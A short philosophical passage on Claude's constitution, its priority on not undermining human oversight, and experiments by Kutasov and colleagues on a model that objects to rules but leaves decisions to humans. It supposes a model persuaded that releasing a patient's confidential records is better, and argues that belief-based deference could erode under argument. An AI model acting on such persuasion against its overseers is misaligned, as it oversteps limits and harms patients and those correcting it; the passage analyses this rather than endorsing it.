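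In passages of Claude's constitution that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Anthropic says it cares more about Claude's ethical practice than its theorising, and hopes that Claude can be ethical without first resolving difficult philosophical questions, as people can. Claude's ethics must also operate within certain hard constraints and give priority to "broad safety", which mainly means not undermining legitimate human efforts to oversee and correct it. Anthropic says it sets this priority because it worries that its attempt to give Claude good values will fail. Anthropic thus relies on people to correct a bad value if Claude's own judgement does not.

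In the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, the most effective added instruction described a similar compromise, in which the model objects openly to a rule it finds unjust and argues for changing it, but leaves the final decision to humans. A model that does this can alert its developers to a mistake without acting on every argument that convinces it.

The compromise fits poorly with the desire-as-belief thesis. Suppose an argument convinces the model that releasing a patient's records would be better than keeping them secret. If its desires have to match its beliefs about what is good, its desire to release them must now grow stronger. It will leave the decision to humans only if it believes that doing so is better still, perhaps because it knows that clever arguments could mislead it. But that is another belief about what is good, and someone could argue against it too. A model with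 a basic Humean desire to defer would not have this weakness. But if its developers had taught it to defer to the wrong people, no argument about whom it ought to obey would change that desire.
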